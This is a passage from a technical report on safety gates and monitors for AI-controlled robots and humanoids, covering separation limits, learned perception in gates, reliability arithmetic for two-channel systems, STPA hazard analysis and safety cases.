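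However, the gap between the person and the robot would shrink by 0.89 metres before the robot stopped, even without any allowances. The rule leaves out the distance the person walks while the robot brakes. At constant deceleration, the suggested constant is large enough only if the robot is moving at 6.4 metres a second or more, four times as fast as the person. A larger constant fixes the problem, and Huang and colleagues expect engineers to verify the rules and do not claim full certification. Their hardware shows that redundancy can be cheap, but the second board would apply the same faulty rule as the first.

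### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Engineers developed all of these functions mainly for machines that, unlike humanoids, can safely lose power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the technology chief of the safety company FORT Robotics, warns that a category 0 stop leaves a walking humanoid unable to catch itself, and that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

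Agility's latest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall. Walking at 1 metre a second, it has about 65 joules of kinetic energy. By a rough calculation, a fall that takes its centre of mass from 0.9 metres up to near the floor releases about 1,140 joules, almost 18 times as much. If the robot topples at full length, it also reaches a person standing 1.21 metres away. The separation formula counts that distance as safe because it assumes that the robot stays where it stopped.

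Sitting or squatting is a better safe state, but the robot needs its legs, battery and balance software to get there, so these become part of the safety function, along with the button and the relay. The difficulty is greatest when a learned network does the balancing, as in Figure's Helix 02, because the gate would be disconnecting the component that keeps the robot upright. Such a robot needs a fallback controller that can take over mid-step and keep it balanced.

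### Digit's safety controllers

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes what the company learned from its own robots as it changed their protection over several generations of Digit. This is a vendor's account and gives no figures for falls or injuries, but it includes a design that made things worse.

Up to the third generation, Digit's only safety-rated protection was a remote stop button. Agility then added an external safety controller. When communication between this controller and the robot failed, the system failed closed, which would have been right for an arm bolted to a table but made Digit fall over.

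The next version had its safety controller on board, so the controller could step in without an outside link when the main computer made a mistake. Agility also added a handheld control unit for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before the power goes off, including when communication fails. heise reports that the controller's safety functions correspond to level d. A March 2025 Business Wire release presented the network safety protocol as part of the same upgrade. Agility doesn't explain which software balances the robot during the stop, or what happens if that software has failed.

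The company judged that even this was not enough to protect people nearby, and kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers. At a 2025 trade show, its product chief, Melonee Wise, said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids (Tech Briefs, 2025). By cooperative safety she meant that a person and a robot can be in the same place without handling the same object.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as its first robot designed to work near people without barriers. The company's business chief argues in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots, so Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove barriers. Digit 5 uses sensors and AI software to detect people, then moves around them, stops or sits down. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*,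 a separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close.

Sitting down is a sensible response for a robot of this kind, but there is no evidence yet that it works. Agility's technology chief says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that the company is still building its safety case, and the new protection depends on learned person detection. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports Agility's claim that Digit 4 passed an independent assessment against US workplace safety standards on a customer's production line. Digit 4 worked behind barriers, so that result doesn't apply to Digit 5. Agility said in a March 2026 Business Wire release that it was on track to deliver a cooperatively safe humanoid that year, but early access is now due in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of 2027.

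### A standard for robots that balance

Assessors have no finished international standard for judging a robot like Digit 5. BSI, the British standards body, explains the gap in its notice of a proposed new standard. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobile robots, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial workplaces.

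The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. The project was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, told an industry conference that publication is planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea. Digit 5 is due to go on sale before then. Work on the standard began in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, which Franklin called fast for a standard, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

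The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid that clears tables in a home is out of scope. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A second part will cover how customers integrate the robots into a particular workplace.

China may move faster and make its rules binding. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the industry ministry invited comments in December 2026 on plans to write mandatory national standards for humanoids, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety. The report gives no technical limits for either.

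### Harm at a permitted speed

A robot can obey every limit in this section and still hurt someone. An arm may carry a pan of boiling water at 0.2 metres a second, below its monitored speed limit, and slowly tip it over a worker's hand. Opening a gripper is a small, slow movement, but it can drop a 20-kilogram box on someone's foot. Force limits help if the arm presses on a person, but they do not make a hot pan or a knife safe.

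Keeping people at a distance would prevent many of these injuries, but only when the robot's job allows it. Wise pointed out that mobile warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while humanoids have to touch things to be useful. A robot that hands someone a cup has to come closer than the separation distance, and speed and separation monitoring would stop it just before it finished.

In a conventional factory cell, engineers address such hazards one at a time. They might allow the gripper to open only when a scale under the shelf registers the weight of the box. This works because the robot does the same job every day. A user can give a VLA a new job in one sentence, and a safety assessment for moving boxes doesn't cover pouring water. Unless the safety functions change too, somebody has to restrict which instructions the robot accepts.

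Stopping can also do harm. A robot that stops with a box half on a shelf may let it fall, and one that stops in the middle of pouring may keep pouring. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to break off each action, then at random points withdraw the robot's permission to move and compare what it does with the approved plan.

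## What the gate can and cannot perceive

A gate can refuse a command only because of a condition that its designers specified and its sensors can measure. A laser scanner that sweeps the floor at ankle height won't stop an arm from hitting a hand on the table. A filter that measures only distances will let a robot pour coffee over a laptop, because the gripper stays well clear of everything. Engineers can often close such gaps with another sensor or another rule. But sometimes a safe situation and a dangerous one produce nearly the same measurements. Wan and colleagues prove that no gate can be both reliable and useful in such cases.

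### A glass that may not be there

Suppose the arm clearing the table is about to move its gripper through a space that the gate's depth camera measures as empty. Depth cameras often miss clear glass, so a wine glass may be standing there. The command is viable if the space is empty, but not if the glass is there.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the gate admits the command when the glass is there, and $\beta$ the probability that it refuses the command when the space is empty. Let $\delta$ measure how well the gate's measurements distinguish the two situations. To be exact, $\delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any event that depends on the measurements. It is 0 if the measurements have the same distribution in both situations and 1 if they never overlap. Then

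$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the permitted risk $\alpha$ is 0.01, the gate admits the command at most 1 percent of the time when the glass is there. Whether it admits the command depends on the measurements, so the probability can be at most 0.2 higher when the space is empty. The gate therefore admits the safe command at most 21 percent of the time and refuses it at least 79 percent of the time. The same argument works for any values of $\delta$ and $\alpha$ and any method of deciding.

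A $\delta$ of 0.2 is low. If the glass were there half the time, someone guessing from the measurements whether it was there would be right at most 60 percent of the time. To refuse the safe command only 5 percent of the time at the same risk, the gate needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.94, which would let the same person guess right 97 percent of the time.

More measurements raise $\delta$, but slowly. Suppose the measurements have independent Gaussian noise, and the glass shifts the average reading by $s$ standard deviations of that noise. After $T$ measurements,

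$$\delta \le \frac{\sqrt{T}}{2}\,s$$

With $s$ at 0.1, reaching a $\delta$ of 0.94 takes at least 354 measurements, or about 12 seconds at 30 images a second. If the glass doesn't affect the readings from any camera position, $s$ is zero and extra images don't help.

No algorithm can work out from the same measurements whether a glass is there, but the robot can still work safely at this table. Engineers can exclude the ambiguous case, for instance by allowing only opaque cups. They can also have the gate admit only commands that are viable with or without the glass, such as crossing the table above the height of the tallest glass. If no such command exists, the fallback has to take over, and it too must be safe in both situations. An operator might also knowingly accept some risk of a broken glass.

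### An estimate that must hold for the whole run

A real gate has to consider many possible situations, not just two. If $C$ is the region of possible states that the gate of Wan and colleagues maintains, its approved set must satisfy

$$\hat A \subseteq \bigcap_{x \in C} A_{\text{viable}}(x)$$

A better sensor shrinks $C$, so the gate can admit more commands. The safety argument stays the same, because it depends only on whether $C$ contains the true state.

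The region that a person tracker reports has to contain the person at every step, so the guarantee has to cover the whole run. If a tracker's region contains the person 99.9 percent of the time in tests, then at 20 decisions a second it is wrong 72 times an hour on average. Any one of those errors could let the arm hit the person if the model happens to move it toward them.

Hard limits on sensor error and obstacle speed can guarantee that an obstacle is within a calculated region. If a distance sensor is never off by more than 4 centimetres and nothing nearby moves faster than 1 metre a second, an obstacle is within 14 centimetres of its measured position a tenth of a second later. The next measurement gives another region, and the obstacle must be where the two overlap. This calculation needs no probabilities, but the guarantee fails if anything exceeds the assumed speed limit, as a running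 person would.

The statistical alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of regions that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. It remains valid even if the software inspects the data as they arrive and decides when to stop. Wan and colleagues caution that existing methods need further assumptions when the estimated quantity changes over time, as a person's position does. A gate that estimates several quantities also needs wider intervals. For 13 quantities, a joint guarantee of 95 percent takes intervals of about 2.89 standard deviations each way, compared with 1.96 for a single quantity.

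### When the gate and the controller share perception

Suppose the learned controller's perception software outputs a list of nearby objects, and the gate reads the same list. If the list omits a person, the controller may plan a path through them. The gate computes the distance to every object on the list and finds nothing wrong. If the software always misses people who are crouching, the list is the same with or without a crouching person, so $\delta$ is zero for this gate.

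Perception Simplex, a 2024 design for self-driving cars, avoids this by giving the gate its own perception. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain how it works. A conventional algorithm groups the points from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, into clusters. It doesn't identify objects and only establishes that something is there. Detection is guaranteed for an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

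$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ 0.2 metres, for example, the gate would be certain to detect a half-metre obstacle from 30 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 30 metres from a speed of up to 15 metres a second, so that would be its speed limit. If the learned perception misses an obstacle that the lidar algorithm has found to be critical, the gate brakes the car to a stop.

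This gate has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex reduces these needless stops by letting the gate use the learned lane detection. The gate then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles in lanes further away.

Safety standards normally forbid a gate from relying on unverified learned outputs, so Bansal and colleagues derive conditions for an exception. They draw the car's software as a graph, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function can cause a fault in another. The gate may use a learned output only if no chain of arrows connects it with the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition. A preprocessing step that feeds the obstacle detector doesn't, because one fault there could make the detector and the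 gate miss the same obstacle. The condition also excludes functions that depend on the detected obstacles, such as the route planner, because using them would create a loop in the graph that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, that lane detection is correct and that obstacles don't move towards the car.

In a simulator, Bansal and colleagues made a learned driving model ignore an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in every run without a gate and stopped in every run with either of two gates, Perception Simplex and a version that could also use lane detection. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car without a gate completed its route in all ten runs, since the obstacle wasn't in its way. It completed 1 of 10 runs with Perception Simplex and 7 of 10 with the lane-detection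 version, with no collisions under either.

In the new design, the gate can also report the obstacle to the planner, so that the planner can propose a new path before the gate brakes. In another simulator, a car whose planner could use this report completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

The gain has a cost if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault corrupts the driving command directly, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane fault misleads the gate. With both faults present, the probability of a bad command is $f_1$ under Perception Simplex and

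$$f_1 + f_2 f_3\,(1 - f_1)$$

under Synergistic Simplex. If the three values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, it rises from 10 to about 50 percent, compared with 91 percent for a car with no gate. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, which is true only if $f_3$ is small.

They also argue that a car with wrong lane estimates is in danger whatever its gate does. This is a fair point about motorways, but a slow car can drift half a metre without hitting anything if its gate still brakes for the obstacle the lidar has found.

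The lane and obstacle outputs could well be wrong at the same time, because the driving model in these tests computes both from the same camera images and lidar scans. The graph condition forbids a path between the two functions but allows them to share a source, so low sun could degrade both. The gate also uses the lanes to permit commands it would otherwise block, so a lane error can make it less safe.

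### Learned components in the gate

A car's gate often only needs to detect that something is there, because a car shouldn't hit anything. A humanoid in a warehouse has to pick up boxes and reach into shelves, yet stay more than a metre away from people. Its gate must therefore tell a person from a box, even when a pallet hides the person's legs. Hand-written rules do this poorly and neural networks are the only practical method so far, which is the best argument for a learned component in the gate.

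According to NVIDIA, Agility is building new person detection for its Digit robot on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos safety software. The computer includes a safety processor with its own power, clock and connections, isolated from the part that runs large neural networks, so the safety logic can keep running if that part crashes. But even a correct program on the safety processor will make the wrong decision if the network has missed a person.

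NVIDIA also offers a design that puts the cameras on the building's walls. A network tracks people and vehicles, and a separate monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. The safety processor can then stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily mute the robot's own protection.

The example is a forklift that loads trailers. Its sensors mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The safety processor mutes the forklift's onboard protection when the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras find nobody in the loading area. It turns the protection back on when a worker enters the area or the monitor reports a fault, such as steam in front of a camera. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

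An image monitor of this kind can detect steam or a failed lamp. But if the network overlooks a worker in a clear, well-lit image, there may be no alarm, and the forklift's own protection is off. The software also discards events that fall below a confidence threshold or arrive too late. Developers can adjust both rules, and they need to make sure that a late or doubtful sighting of a person never leaves the protection off. NVIDIA doesn't say how often the system misses people.

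A person detector that could only add stops would be easy to accept, because if it missed someone, people would be no less safe than without it. But the robot would still have to keep its distance from every box in case it was a person. Productivity improves when the robot is allowed to work closer because the detector finds nobody, but this is also when a mistake by the detector is most dangerous.

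Some researchers have replaced the whole gate with a network. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one for a wheeled robot with a single colour camera in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters for Dynamic Visual Navigation*. In simulation, they ran a barrier-function filter given the true positions of obstacles and recorded its corrections. They then trained the network to output the same corrections from three recent images, the robot's speed and the proposed command. The barrier-function filter had to ignore any person who did not appear in those images, because the network could not have learned to react to people missing from its input.

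Because corrections are rare, a network can score well in training by repeating the proposed command. To counter this, Yoo and colleagues also trained the network to report whether a person was in view. They added a safety margin for people who change speed or direction.

Across three simulated places and three navigation models, the gate raised the share of runs without a collision from 53.0 to 86.1 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for the true-state filter. The robot still hit the person in 10.8 percent of runs, half the rate without a filter. Without the margin for changes in walking speed and direction, the rate would have been 15.3 percent. On a real robot, runs with a collision fell from 51 to 19 of 90, and collisions with people fell from 29 to 10. These are good results for one cheap camera. But each place needed its own simulation and its own trained network, so a robot that moved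 to a new building would need a new gate.

In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) trained a guard that estimates the collision risk of each proposed command. It admits the command if the risk is low, makes a small correction if it is moderate, and lets a learned recovery controller take over if it is high. The guard cut the collision rate of a simulated Panda arm from 70 percent to zero over 100 episodes. In a large simulated maze, the rate fell only from 65.3 to 41.3 percent, so testing the method only on the arm would have greatly overstated its reliability.

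Nobody can verify a learned gate for every input, which is the same problem that made the learned controller need a gate. A learned gate may still prevent many accidents, but engineers can't use it to prove that no others will happen.

### Hazards that distance does not capture

To stop a robot from pouring coffee over a laptop, a gate must determine that the cup is full, that the object below it is electronic and that the next movement will tip the cup. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists similar hazards, such as placing a heavy object on a fragile surface, destabilising a stack or gripping something from an unsafe side. None of these hazards can be defined by a fixed distance between two objects.

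Their filter takes its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". It is a learned version of a reachability filter, in which a network rates how safe each proposed command is under that rule. If the rating is too low, the filter tries other commands and picks the passing one nearest to the proposed command. It processes images and text with the vision-language part of π0.5, so if it guarded π0.5, it would share that model's perception.

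Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in 50 simulated scenes for each task. In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal, and in Safe Wipe, it wipes a dirty patch. In both, it must avoid the objects named in the rule.

| | No filter | Filter given true positions | Filter given camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Safe Grab, task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
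| Safe Wipe, collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe, task success | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The filter did respond to the wording. In a separate Safe Grab test with images, the arm touched an object that the rule didn't mention in 74 percent of runs and the forbidden object in 26 percent. But the collision rates in the table are far too high for a gate. Perception is only part of the reason, since the rates were also high when the filter had the exact positions. The rules in both tasks were still about distance, and the simulator supplied the distances for training. It is not known whether such a filter could learn to prevent a spill.

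Developers would need a way to detect spills in order to train on them. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could detect from an image that the robot had disturbed a forbidden object, for instance by touching, tipping or spilling it. The test used 250 images with a violation and 250 without. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but detected only 56.4 percent of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6 percent but also wrongly flagged 64 percent of the images without a violation. Several models classified almost every image as safe. Better models would help, but an opaque cup seen from the side may look the same full or empty. Wan and colleagues' inequality implies that a gate relying on such an image must either block nearly all tipping of the cup above the laptop or accept the risk of a spill.

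*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only before the robot starts, to translate written laboratory rules into a fixed format. For example, one rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite because they form toxic chlorine gas. Its translation records the type of hazard, the two substances, the actions covered (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response, which is to block the action. Ordinary software compiles this into a monitor. When the controller proposes to pour, the monitor looks up what is in both containers and blocks the action if the contents are incompatible. People can read every translated rule before the robot starts.

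In 100 scripted scenarios, monitors built from correct, human-checked translations caught 54 of 70 dangerous cases. The other 16 needed checks that the software doesn't have, such as tracking a reaction that releases heat. With automatic translation, the monitors caught 41, 13 fewer because of translation errors, and raised false alarms in 7 of the 30 safe scenarios.

Yang and colleagues also report that LabGuard reduced unsafe events from 39.5 percent of episodes with an untrained translator to 23.8 percent with their best one. They tested both translators on rules from a kind of document absent from the training data. The figures don't compare a guarded robot with an unguarded one. The best translator reproduced the exact condition for only 23 percent of these rules.

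One test compared the complete guard with its plain limits on joint positions and speeds, using a weak controller that poured liquid. The complete guard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. The limits alone reduced them to 0.9, so most of the improvement was possible without any chemistry rules.

All of LabGuard's tests were in simulation, where the monitors receive the contents, volume and temperature of every container. Hydrochloric acid looks like water, so in a real laboratory the monitor could not distinguish them with a camera alone. The laboratory would have to track its containers with barcodes and scales, and the gate would then depend on somebody having labelled the beaker correctly.

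## How much risk a gate removes, and how that is argued

A thousand robots that each work 5,000 hours a year accumulate 5 million hours. At an average of one serious injury per million hours, the fleet seriously injures five people a year. Claiming a rate below $10^{-6}$ an hour is therefore modest, but even that is very hard to support by running the robots and counting injuries.

### 342 years without an injury

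If injuries happen at random at a rate $\lambda$, the probability of getting through $t$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A test supports a rate below $10^{-6}$ with 95 percent confidence if a robot with exactly that rate would pass it only 5 percent of the time. This requires

$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-6}} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{6} \text{ hours}$$

That is 342 years for one robot, or 125 days for a thousand robots running day and night. A test that allows for one injury has to last 4.7 million hours. The model also has to stay the same throughout, but the Siemens team retrained π0.5 three times in about two weeks. In two weeks, a thousand robots accumulate 336,000 hours, which supports a claim of at most one injury in about 112,000 hours. Running such a test without a gate would also put people at risk of injury.

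Testing the model in simulation is faster but leaves out much of the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the complete system behaves correctly or fails safely.

A gate is quicker to test because engineers don't have to wait for the model to make a mistake. They can push a dummy hand towards the arm every ten seconds and check that the arm stops. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers it feasible to show by random testing that a component fails in as few as one in 10,000 demands, or situations in which it has to act. By the formula above, this takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or 83 hours at one demand every ten seconds.

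Demands in the test must occur with the same probabilities as in real use, which is difficult to arrange for a robot in a home. A failure rate of one in 10,000 demands is still too high if the gate has to act every hour, because the robot would then injure someone at a rate of $10^{-4}$ an hour, a hundred times the target.

### A component that may be perfect

It is tempting to multiply. If the controller and the gate each fail in one demand in a thousand, both should fail together in one in a million. This is true only if their failures are independent, and experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers cannot assume this. Some demands are harder than others. Suppose all the failures occur in the 1 percent of cases where a hand in a dark sleeve lies on a dark table, and each component fails in a tenth of those. Each then fails once in a thousand demands overall, but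 they fail together in

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$$

of all demands, a hundred times more often than the multiplication predicts.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. It came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim the code was error-free, so the system was required to fail at most once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

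On a robot, the learned controller takes the place of the complex system and the gate that of the simple one. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the controller fails on a random demand, for example by continuing to move when it should stop. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the gate is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Harm requires the controller to fail and the gate to be imperfect, so

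$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of the gate as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. Therefore, once both probabilities are known, a controller failure on one demand does not change the probability that the gate is perfect.

A $p_B$ of 1 percent does not mean that the gate misses one hand in a hundred. It means that among gates built and checked this carefully, one in a hundred would contain a fault. The bound assumes that such a gate fails whenever the controller does, which is very pessimistic. The other assumptions are easier to break:

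- either component can make the robot safe on its own, with very little shared machinery between them;
- "perfect" refers to the real safety requirement, which the written specification may have got wrong;
- the hardware works.

Assessors also have to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If the controller fails a test because somebody misunderstood a requirement, the gate's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability $C$, for causes that defeat both components, and use $C + p_A p_B$ as a conservative total. If $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $p_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ is $10^{-2}$, the total is $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per demand. Lowering both $p_A$ and $p_B$ to $10^{-4}$ reduces their product to $10^{-8}$, but the total is still about $10^{-5}$ because $C$ hasn't changed.

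British assessors commonly reject any claim below $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, because they always have some doubt about the requirements. Under this rule, they would have rejected AECL's figure of $10^{-11}$ for the Therac-25.

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid estimating $C$ when the doubts about the two components are connected. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 percent sure that $p_B$ is too, they can be at least 85 percent sure that the product is below $10^{-8}$. This gives a confidence level rather than an overall probability of failure. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a second component that is only "quasi-perfect".

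The result is of limited use for robots. Without a gate, π0.5 hit something in 82.9 percent of the SafeLIBERO episodes. Those scenes are deliberately difficult, but if a controller fails on most demands, $p_A$ is close to 1 and the safety argument depends almost entirely on the gate. A gate that uses a neural network to detect people will eventually miss someone, so it is certain to be imperfect and $p_B$ is 1. The bound is then $p_A$, the same as for a robot with no gate. To get credit for the accidents that such a gate does prevent, engineers have to test the controller and the gate on the same demands and count how often both fail together.

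### A monitor that the aircraft ignored

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows what $C$ has to cover. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system relied on the one rated healthier to send the commands. That computer could no longer send anything, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

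A separate device monitored the fuel levels and raised a warning, but the flight warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had better data. The crew noticed the problem and landed in Amsterdam.

The requirements for both components defined a healthy computer in the same mistaken way. A robot would have the equivalent fault if its motor drives ignored the gate's stop signal while the main computer reported normal operation. More tests of the gate alone would not reveal this fault.

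### How often the gate has to act

A gate's hardware can also wear out or break. Suppose it fails dangerously, without the gate detecting the failure, at a rate $\lambda$ of $10^{-7}$ an hour, the boundary between performance levels d and e, and that engineers test the gate once a year and repair it if necessary. Suppose also that once an hour the model outputs a command that would injure someone, and that after an injury the robot stays off until somebody repairs the gate.

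The gate breaks about once in 1,140 years of operation. When it does, the model's next dangerous command arrives within about an hour, long before the yearly test would find the fault. The robot therefore injures people about as often as the gate breaks, or $10^{-7}$ times an hour. Reducing the model's dangerous commands to one a day makes almost no difference, because the injury still happens about a day after the gate breaks.

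The improvement matters only if the model errs less often than engineers test the gate. At one dangerous command in ten years, a broken gate waits half a year on average for its test, and there is roughly a one-in-twenty chance that the model errs in that time. The rate drops to about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ an hour. In general, with $d$ dangerous commands an hour and a test every $T$ hours, the rate is

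$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-dT}}{dT}\right)$$

which is close to $\lambda$ when $dT$ is large and to $\lambda dT/2$ when it is small. More frequent tests can achieve the same as a better model. With one dangerous command a day and an automatic test every hour, the rate is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, provided the test detects every fault and stops the robot at once.

This calculation assumes that the gate's failures are independent of the model's errors. Suppose instead that one dangerous command in a thousand has a cause that also defeats the gate, such as a voltage dip or glare from a low sun in both cameras.

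| Dangerous commands from the model | Injuries per hour from broken gate hardware | Injuries per hour from shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| One an hour | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| One a day | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| One in ten years | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |

If the controller makes an error every hour, shared causes lead to an injury every 1,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as broken hardware does. Even if only one error in 100,000 had a shared cause, the rate would be $10^{-5}$ an hour, still a hundred times the rate from broken hardware. A more reliable relay would therefore barely reduce the risk, but a second sensor of a different type could reduce it a great deal.

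A better model reduces the last column, but probably by less than the table implies, because training tends to remove the easy mistakes first. The hand in the dark sleeve may remain a problem for both the model and the gate, so a larger proportion of the remaining errors are ones they share.

The hardware column covers only random faults, which don't include errors such as a wrongly entered speed limit. Littlewood and Rushby's bound covers design mistakes but not hardware faults, so a developer needs both calculations. Neither calculation establishes that the gate's rule is the right one.

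Gates can also cause harm by acting when they shouldn't, and Littlewood and Rushby include this harm in the total risk. If a gate stops a humanoid needlessly once in 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of those stops makes the robot fall on somebody, the needless stops alone cause $10^{-6}$ injuries an hour, ten times as many as the broken hardware would cause.

### Finding the unsafe commands in advance

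To check that a gate has the right rules, engineers first need a list of what could go wrong. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed a method for this called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts from the losses people want to prevent and a diagram of which component controls which. For each command in the diagram, analysts then look for situations in which it would be unsafe:

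- the command is missing when the robot needs it;
- the command itself causes the danger;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it ends too soon or lasts too long.

Each match is an unsafe control action. The analysts then work out how it could come about and write a requirement to prevent it.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a warehouse robot at Amazon Robotics that drives at up to 2 metres a second among people. It lists nine unsafe control actions, including a missing stop command when a person is within braking distance and permission to move again while the person is still 0.8 metres away.

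In most of his scenarios nothing has broken, so calculations of hardware failure would not cover them. People wear yellow vests that were rare in the training data. The warehouse changes its lighting, and over three months the perception model's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 percent without triggering an alarm. Fifty robots work in a system designed for twenty, and a delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds, long enough for a robot at full speed to travel an extra 32 centimetres.

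Negri turns the list into eight requirements, each with a measurable target. After detecting a person, the robot must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. He proposes a supervisor that checks for unfamiliar inputs, sensor faults and delays, and slows or stops the robot. These are targets for a design still in development, and the pilot of ten robots has not yet taken place.

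Some of the targets are also low for a safety argument. The perception software has to detect 98 percent of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, so it could miss 1,000 hazards and still meet the target. At that rate, a robot that encounters one hazard an hour would miss one about every two days. Simpler protection that doesn't depend on the software would have to catch the hazards it misses.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) is a closer precedent for analysing a neural network together with its gate. It studies an uncrewed aircraft whose network flies it in formation with a crewed one, and whose gate prevents collisions and keeps it inside a permitted area. The analysis covers the commands passing between the ground station, the lead pilot and the uncrewed aircraft, as well as those inside the aircraft. The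 external commands matter because a gate may respond correctly to everything the network does and still receive the wrong boundary from the ground.

### A safety case for the table-clearing arm

A safety case is the complete argument that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes Goal Structuring Notation, the usual way to draw one. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report or a proof. The diagram also records the assumptions. Safety cases for learned components often follow ready-made patterns, such as those of the AMLAS framework. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses AMLAS for the object detector of a self-parking car.

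Such an argument works best with a very simple gate, so in this example the table-clearing arm has a light curtain, a row of beams across the middle of the table. The person sits on one side, and the arm clears plastic cups from the other. A safety controller keeps the gripper at least 30 centimetres behind the curtain and limits its speed to 0.25 metres a second. If anything interrupts a beam, the arm makes a category 1 stop.

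The main claim is that the moving arm injures someone at most once in a million hours while doing this job at this table. Six claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | After retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete enough | STPA by two separate teams | Repeat for new tasks, objects or places |
| No command bypasses the gate | Inspection of wiring and software; attempts to get around the gate | Confirm that the update left the gate and its settings unchanged |
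| The gate's logic is correct | Mathematical proof of its short program; review of its limits | Keep, if the program and the rules are unchanged |
| The gate acts in time | Measured delay from beam to braking current, under full load | Repeat if the model shares a processor or network with the gate |
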